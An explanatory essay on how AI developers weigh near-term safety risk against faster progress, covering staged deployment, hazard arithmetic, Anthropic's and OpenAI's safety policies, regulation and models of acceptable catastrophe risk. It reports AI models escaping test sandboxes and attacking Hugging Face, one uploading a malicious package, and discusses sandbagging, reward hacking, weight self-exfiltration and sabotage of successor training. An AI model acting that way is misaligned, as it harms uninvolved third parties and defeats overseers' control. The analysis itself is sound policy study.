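# Accepting near-term safety risk for faster AI progress in staged deployment

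## What exactly is traded when a developer accepts risk for speed?

Companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, regularly have to choose between moving ahead with a new model and holding it back until they understand it better. Moving ahead means accepting near-term safety risk, the chance of serious harm from a model while the company trains, tests or uses it before anyone understands its dangers well. Many developers divide this choice into smaller ones through staged deployment, in which they expose the model to more people, tools and settings in steps. Before each step they place a gate, a decision point with evidence requirements that the model has to meet.

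Suppose a developer reaches one such gate with a newly trained model that is clearly better than its predecessor at programming and research. The tests for dangerous abilities are inconclusive. The model failed the hardest hacking tasks, but the testers suspect that it would succeed with better tools or more attempts. The developer can release the model now or spend six more weeks reducing the uncertainty.

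The case is invented, but similar ones occurred in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, decided that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by September 1, after less than four weeks of further evaluations, the company was convinced that Astra had reached that level.

In a real example of a six-week delay, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as reasoning that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei wants other companies to slow down too, so he has some reason to present the delay as a sacrifice, but six weeks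 would still be nearly half of a three-month lead.

### Who gains and who is exposed

Going ahead brings benefits to users sooner, which matters a great deal to some of them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book, gives the starkest form of this argument, which is that people alive today will die within the century and advanced technology might save some of them. The developer also earns revenue earlier and keeps its competitive position. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common industry standards.

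Speed also benefits research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes AI companies' growing reliance on their own highly capable models for AI research. A better model helps its developer build the next one, so delaying one model can also delay later ones. Precautions take resources as well as time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

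The company, its investors and its customers get most of these early gains, but many more people are exposed to the risks, and the most severe harms could affect everyone. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Neither Hugging Face nor the library's users had agreed to take part in a test.

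### From training run to published weights

Developers first pretrain a frontier model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. This gives the model broad knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a code interpreter, and a grader scores the attempts. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly, which can include reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without achieving what the task's designers intended. During and after training, testers measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and try to provoke it into behaving badly. A failed attempt at a dangerous task is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or the model may have underperformed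 on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

The danger begins before any customer sees the model, because during reinforcement learning the model already runs code and uses tools while its developer knows little about how it will behave.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each advance. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment covers everything beyond that and can take several forms. Limited external access lets chosen partners or testers use the model. General release opens it to anyone with an account, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights lets anyone copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines.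 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) links this range of options to uncertainty about a model's effects at the time of the decision, since different levels of risk may call for different kinds of release.

A model doesn't have to pass through every stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 for a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to make it generally available, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and testing before its release. GPT-5 is known to have had three weeks of testing by outside contractors, though OpenAI may have used and tested it internally for longer.

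Internal deployment is cautious in that few people can use the model. But those few may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, and the model may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and its own weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use attracts none of the public scrutiny that often pushes a company to fix problems with a released product.

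### Which harms can be undone

The most familiar danger is misuse by people, who may be customers or employees. They might use the model to attack a computer network, commit fraud or work towards a biological weapon. As long as the weights stay on its servers, the developer can stop further misuse by closing the account and tightening the filters. Damage to money or data is recoverable, but harm to lives often isn't, because the developer can't reverse deaths or take back a working weapon recipe.

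Unauthorized action by the model is anything it does without permission, such as entering an outside system to finish a task. Often the developer can shut the model down, repair the damage and compensate the victims. Two outcomes listed by Delaney and colleagues are much harder to reverse. A model that copies its own weights to an outside machine has left the developer's control entirely. A model that tampers with its successors' training may do damage that compounds with each generation and that staff may struggle to detect.

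Slow social harms, such as lost jobs, worse public knowledge and power held by fewer people, come from many uses of AI that each look acceptable. Societies have recovered from such harms before, usually through decades of trial and error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would leave no time for this. Developers' risk estimates may omit this kind of harm. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control.

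Irreversible loss of human control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or switch them off, and will not regain the ability. This could happen even if the model had no ill will. A News reports OpenAI's warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

### The arithmetic of a hazard

A developer can tally recoverable harms much as an insurer does, as an expected number of incidents multiplied by a cost. A catastrophe that can happen only once needs different arithmetic, and its basic quantity is the hazard rate: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through the simplest case. A hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, adds up to a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.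 The probability of catastrophe within the year is then

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent.

The probability of catastrophe is a little under 12 percent because each later month's hazard counts only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap between cumulative hazard and probability widens at higher levels. For example, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

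The 1 percent figure comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gives it as an example of a monthly cap on the existential risk that any one company may impose. If five companies each operated at that cap and their hazards added, the cumulative hazard after a year would be 0.6 and the probability of catastrophe about 45 percent. All such figures rest on judgment, since there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the rate.

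Bostrom's book distinguished two sources of hazard, and much of the argument about pace depends on the difference. State hazard grows with the time spent operating a model of a given capability, because every extra month gives the model more chances to do something disastrous. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, however long the advance takes.

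Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard of advancing to the next capability level is 0.20.

| Path to the next level | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 18 months, nothing learned | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 18 months, safety work halves the step hazard | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 24% |

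Slowing down by itself increases total risk here, because it adds six months of state hazard and leaves the step as dangerous as before. The delay lowers total risk only if the extra time reduces the step hazard by more than 0.06, which is 30 percent of its value. Similarly, a complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the general form of this trade. Let A be the level of technology and v the speed at which it rises. If the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level, each small stretch of progress contributes δ(A)/v, the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed then halves the total hazard. If hazard instead comes from advancing and is proportional to speed, each stretch contributes v·f(A) multiplied by 1/v. The speed cancels, so the total depends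 only on how far technology advances.

That cancellation is an assumption, and a developer in a hurry has reason to doubt it. Hazard might rise more than proportionally with speed, for instance because running ten risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same ten in sequence. Going slower then reduces step hazard even if nobody learns anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this case. They also show that faster progress can raise total risk when safeguards improve over time regardless of how far technology has advanced. Laws, institutions and security engineering plausibly improve this way, at least in part.

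The value of the trade then depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured this. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which Gan accepts as grounds for optimism but not as a number a regulator could rely on. Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, and when state risk is low, waiting adds little danger. His judgment applies less clearly to a world where capable models are already in use.

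A developer who waits six weeks before going ahead, at a state hazard of 1 percent a month, takes on about 0.014 of added hazard. If going ahead carries a hazard of 0.10, the extra work done in those weeks has to remove roughly a seventh of it for the delay to break even on catastrophe risk alone. Testing reduces that hazard only if the developer would act differently on a bad result.

### To train, to use, to release

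News reports of a "delayed model" can refer to any of three decisions, each with a different tradeoff. Training incurs step hazard because it creates a more capable system. Using the model internally begins exposure to that system's state hazard and provides most of the research gain. Release brings revenue from customers, but also misuse by strangers and slow social harm.

Developers' rules already treat training, internal deployment and release separately. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, regardless of any plans for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so that permission to train must be renewed.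 Amodei's proposals for legislation, as summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment begins, and would let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release.

The delays of 2026 can be sorted the same way. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, which kept no finished model from customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then held back its release. Gangwar reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That wait restricts only this one internal use. If a developer postpones release by six weeks but gives the model to its researchers on the first day, it delays revenue and misuse by outsiders, but still gets the research gain and the risks of sabotage and of the weights leaving its control.

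## What do developers' safety policies allow, and on what grounds?

Developers make these decisions mostly under safety policies that they wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from the same year, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Both have since added terms that let them consider a rival's conduct.

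### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would normally have to wait. Under a footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold of dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

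Anthropic replaced that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and kept the new approach in version 3.4, effective July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

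The change angered some people who had taken the old promise literally. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on rivals from the start, and that switching from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. The main commitment did read as unconditional, but the footnote already contained an exception that gave Anthropic a way to respond to a careless rival. Version 3.0 made that exception central to the policy.

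Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. For AI that can automate research, it recommends industry-wide controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive from using the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also states that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by acting alone.

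The policy still includes a promise to delay, but only in certain competitive situations. The last row of this table is an inference from what the policy leaves out.

| Competitive situation | What Anthropic commits to | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes that its lead is significant |
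| All competitors at this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

Anthropic also considers a close race likely. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to see when Anthropic could have clear evidence of a safe lead.

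The first two commitments also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration. If normal progress multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, progress at double the rate would multiply it by 81. A model could therefore be dangerous in biology without triggering either promise to delay.

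In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but some other obstacle slowed it by the same amount, since progress might continue at its old rate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it could miss a model that already does most of the research.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy on the pace of development by that date.

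Anthropic's policy relies heavily on disclosure. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If it defends a decision partly by citing the risk that other developers create, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

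Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. When risk from other developers plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. This extra approval is useful because it makes more people answerable for the weakest part of the argument, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which they must refuse.

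### OpenAI's thresholds and its rival clause

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" level when it introduces a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
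|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
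| AI self-improvement | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it externally deploys a model rated High in biology or hacking. A High rating in either area, or in AI self-improvement, also requires security controls to protect the model, starting during development. Only a High rating in hacking requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that makes every researcher faster therefore requires security controls, but no specific safeguards against sabotage unless it is also rated High in hacking.

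At the Critical level, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls, which it had not done when it published this version. The halt therefore lasts only until the company writes a standard and decides that it has met it.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by November 5, OpenAI had released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. In practice, OpenAI has responded to the Critical rating by strengthening safeguards and narrowing access while continuing development.

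According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't specify how sure decision-makers must be that the safeguards work. Two executives could both follow it even if one demanded near certainty and the other accepted a plausible argument.

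The clause about rivals, which dates from the same revision, lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connects the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

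These conditions are better than a simple right to match the least careful company, but they require knowledge that OpenAI may not have. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company can see that a rival has released a model, but much of the rival's monitoring and security is invisible from outside.

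OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. In November, it described a newer process that includes safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, harmful manipulation and AI research, and explores how to handle models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before external launch and, for advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal deployment too. The company also makes a point similar to Anthropic's about collective action, that some safeguards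 protect society only if other developers adopt them.

### If rivals will proceed anyway

The argument about rivals has the most influence on the current policies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on all frontier models together.
2. If this developer stops, others will soon build equally capable models, probably with weaker safeguards.
3. Its own model therefore adds little danger to what would exist anyway.
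4. A developer should judge its decisions by the difference they make.
5. So it may go ahead if this difference is small and the benefits outweigh it.

A developer's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what would exist without it. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" needs scrutiny because each company may see the others' models as unavoidable.

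Suppose three developers, A, B and C, can each release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. An attacker needs only one such model, so the first release creates most of the danger. Each later release adds a little by giving attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass. The hazards below are invented and cover every possible consequence of the releases.

| Developers that release | Cumulative hazard |
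|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 0.090 |
| Two | 0.095 |
| Three | 0.100 |

Each developer's rule allows it to release a model only if the release adds no more than 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. Developer A expects B and C to release, so it compares a world with three models to a world with two. It finds that its own release adds 0.005, half of what its rule allows. B and C make the same calculation, so all three release, and the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent.

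None of the three developers has broken its rule or miscalculated, but their reported contributions add up to only 0.015, which leaves 0.085 of the hazard that nobody has accepted responsibility for. If they do the same with two more generations of models, each adding as much hazard as the first, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.30 and the probability of catastrophe about 26 percent. Each developer still reports adding only 0.005 per release, because it treats the danger from earlier models and from its rivals as given.

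OpenAI's conditions wouldn't clearly prevent this. An extra 0.005 might not count as a meaningful increase in overall risk, and telling whether a developer had weakened its safeguards too far would require comparing them with its rivals'. Anthropic would at least have to acknowledge the high absolute risk in its reports, but its board could still approve the release. A limit on total risk would prevent this if someone had the authority to enforce it on all three.

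In this example, A makes the public only slightly safer by stopping alone. If B and C continue, the hazard falls from 0.100 to 0.095, while A loses its revenue and its position in the race. This is a good reason for A to seek an agreement or a law, but it isn't evidence that the world with three models is acceptably safe.

The example also favours the argument about rivals because it involves a danger for which one model can substitute for another. Unauthorized action by a model is different because the danger comes from the developer's own work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's training and testing had created the danger, and stopping that work would have removed it whatever Anthropic or Google did. If three developers each created an independent hazard of 0.03 from their own models escaping control, any one of them could remove a third of the total hazard by stopping.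 Marginal risk is therefore a much weaker excuse for poor containment during training than for releasing an ability that others already offer.

In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, treats the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it as one of the main factors in whether the transition to advanced AI goes well. He distinguishes individual developers' caution from coordination between developers and from outside enforcement. Individual caution can help without coordination if the developer's own models are a large part of the danger, or if others respond by becoming more cautious too.

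The effect of a delay also depends on who is ahead. If a developer with a three-month lead waits six weeks, it is still first, and the world gets six more weeks to prepare for the new capability. If the second-placed developer waits instead, the capability arrives no later. The leader's delay may also slow its rivals, who learn from what it releases. CNA reports that OpenAI sees groups trying to "distill" its models, which means using their outputs to train other models. A developer that assumes its rivals would have made the same progress anyway ignores how its own work speeds them up.

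This supports Anthropic's decision to keep a firmer promise for the case where it leads. But the policy requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model. A lead of a few months may fail that test, even though using part of it to delay could help.

### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Anthropic's leaders also offer a reason to want a place near the front of the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company can improve the choices of others. His argument can be put this way:

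1. Better safety practices make a large difference to total risk.
2. Other companies copy a careful competitor's practices, for instance to attract staff and customers.
3. They copy more when that competitor is at the front.
4. The reduction in risk exceeds the danger from making the race faster.
5. So a safety-minded developer should stay at or near the frontier.

Amodei calls companies' copying of each other's responsible practices a "Race to the Top". His evidence comes partly from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

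OpenAI's own policy offers better evidence that safety policies spread between companies. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. It also credits Meta with helping to inform its criteria for which dangers to track. Meta's example suggests that a company doesn't need the best model to influence other companies' policies. Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

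Amodei's account is less convincing on whether Anthropic's influence outweighs the acceleration it causes. He acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He considers Anthropic's record good overall and says that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, but he doesn't estimate how much danger its influence removed or by how many months its models sped up other companies. Without those estimates, a reader could conclude from the same record that Anthropic's effect was bad overall.

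Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the best available safety practice would still be inadequate for superintelligence, reaching both sooner is not worthwhile. The disagreement is largely about how good that practice can be. Someone who thinks careful engineering can make the risk very small has much more reason to accept some acceleration in exchange for spreading such engineering than someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

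The argument also has no natural stopping point, because a company can justify almost any new model by saying that it needs the model to stay influential. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but a more useful limit would state in advance what evidence would convince it. The company's financial interests make this more important. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its stock market debut in November, and investors will generally prefer the interpretation of its mission that permits another release.

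### The benefits that people lose by waiting

The argument from benefits is the easiest to accept in part:

1. More capable models will help people in ways that existing models can't.
2. Delay means that some people receive this help later or never.
3. A developer should count these losses as well as the harms of going ahead.
4. So caution needs a justification too, and going ahead can be right even when some risk remains.

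OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, new treatments, new businesses and defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects a complete halt for similar reasons, and because of the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Both companies still accept limits on pace. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

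Delaying a release causes real losses, but a developer can easily overstate them by counting the benefits of AI in general. In a six-week delay, users lose six weeks of whatever the new model offers over the best one they already have. That loss is small for a medical researcher who can do most of a project with the existing model, but much larger if only the new model can find a treatment and patients will die before it arrives. The developer should also subtract the work it will have to redo if it releases the model too early and has to withdraw it.

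Releasing a model only to selected users can preserve some of the benefits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and CNA reports that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, of which 588 were previously unknown. Defenders need this ability, but giving it to everyone at once could help attackers before the fixes arrive. The benefits are therefore a reason to give defenders early access, but they don't by themselves support general release.

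Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's specifies how much catastrophe risk such benefits could justify. Anthropic requires an explanation of why benefits justify risks, while OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. Both companies leave the decisive judgment to people whose company gains from going ahead.

### What the law adds

Laws in Europe and the United States have begun to make parts of these voluntary policies mandatory. The laws mostly require developers to set, publish and follow standards, but leave much of the content of those standards to the developers.

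The European Union comes closest to barring developers from proceeding when risks are unacceptable. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harms to public health, safety and society. Developers can show that they comply by following the July 2025 Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must define in advance the level of systemic risk they consider acceptable, include a margin for uncertainty, and proceed with development or release only if the model meets those criteria. Otherwise, they must reduce the risk or hold the model back.

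This is stricter than asking whether a model adds much to the danger from rival models, because the code focuses on the risk from the model itself. But the developer still chooses the criteria, so a company that sets a generous limit can comply while accepting a high level of risk, unless the European Commission challenges the limit. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how demanding the Commission will be.

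California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain material changes. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer ignores its published framework. But a developer can stay within the law if it weakens the framework openly and gives its reasons, so SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause.

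New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's 2025 version would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Instead of that ban, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

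The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI wants shared standards that would require adequate safeguards before a model passes each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Such a standard could solve the problem of the three developers above, but only if it limited their combined risk and an outside body could check what each was doing. Current American state law lets regulators punish a developer for breaking its own published rules, but gives them no general power to refuse a release because the total risk is too high.

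## How much risk could the benefits justify, and who may impose it?

Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a chance of catastrophe the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from zero to 97 percent, depending on how dangerous AI is and how much people value longer lives, greater wealth and humanity's survival after their own deaths.

### Longer lives in exchange for a risk of extinction

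The 97 percent figure comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would increase the life expectancy of people who are already alive. His simplest model has only two options, which are to launch immediately or never. Let P be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L0 the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L1 the number they would have left after a successful launch. Launching increases life expectancy if

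(1 − P) × L1 > L0.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years and L1 at 1,400, so P can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. Forty years is probably too low, because people who reach 30 live past 73 on average, but using 50 years would only lower the limit to 96 percent. For the 1,400 years, he assumes medicine that keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, a person lives another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average.

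The second input is far more speculative, since nobody knows whether such medicine is possible or how many people would receive it. But the limit stays high even if the medicine is unlikely. If a launch that avoided catastrophe had only a 5 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 108 years, 70 of them from the 5 percent chance, and the limit would be 63 percent.

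The limit also applies only to a choice between now and never, which no developer faces. About 170,000 people die every day, so a six-week delay means about 7 million deaths, or 0.09 percent of the world's population. If those people would otherwise have lived to receive the new medicine, a delay that reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.09 percentage points saves lives overall. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's 97 percent limit and still think a developer should wait six weeks for a modest improvement in safety. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting, and many of them favour a short pause before full deployment.

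### How the limit changes with what people value

The simplest model values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Many people care less about distant years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, Bostrom's figure of 40 years of life expectancy without launching is worth about 18 present years, and his figure of 1,400 years after a successful launch is worth about 33. A successful launch would then less than double the value of a life instead of multiplying it by 35, so the acceptable risk falls to 44 percent.

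People may also value each extra year less when they already expect to live a long time. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this by making the value of a life proportional to its length to the power 0.74, so doubling the length multiplies the value by only 1.67. The table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

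| Assumptions | Highest P at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% |
| All years count equally, but launching adds only 20 years | 33% |

These adjustments lower the limit but leave it high, partly because the assumed person is still quite willing to gamble. With a power of 0.74 and no discounting, this person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Most people would probably consider that reckless. Bostrom takes the power from health economics research, and applying it to lives of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

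Giving priority to the worst-off, by contrast, would justify more risk, though Bostrom doesn't calculate a new limit. People who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 71 percent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 percent.

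Bostrom discusses an important exception, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad for a person, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The young then have the most to lose, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and a successful launch has much less benefit. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that people undervalue late years because those years now bring illness and isolation. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but weaker evidence about whether they would endanger their grandchildren to do so.

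### When more wealth stops being worth the danger

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept for faster economic growth. He assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, society can use the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth it has gained.

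His utility function gives the value of a year of life to a person who consumes an amount c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never rise above ū. Jones gives death a utility of zero and chooses ū to fit the value Americans place on their lives. American policy implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, around six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

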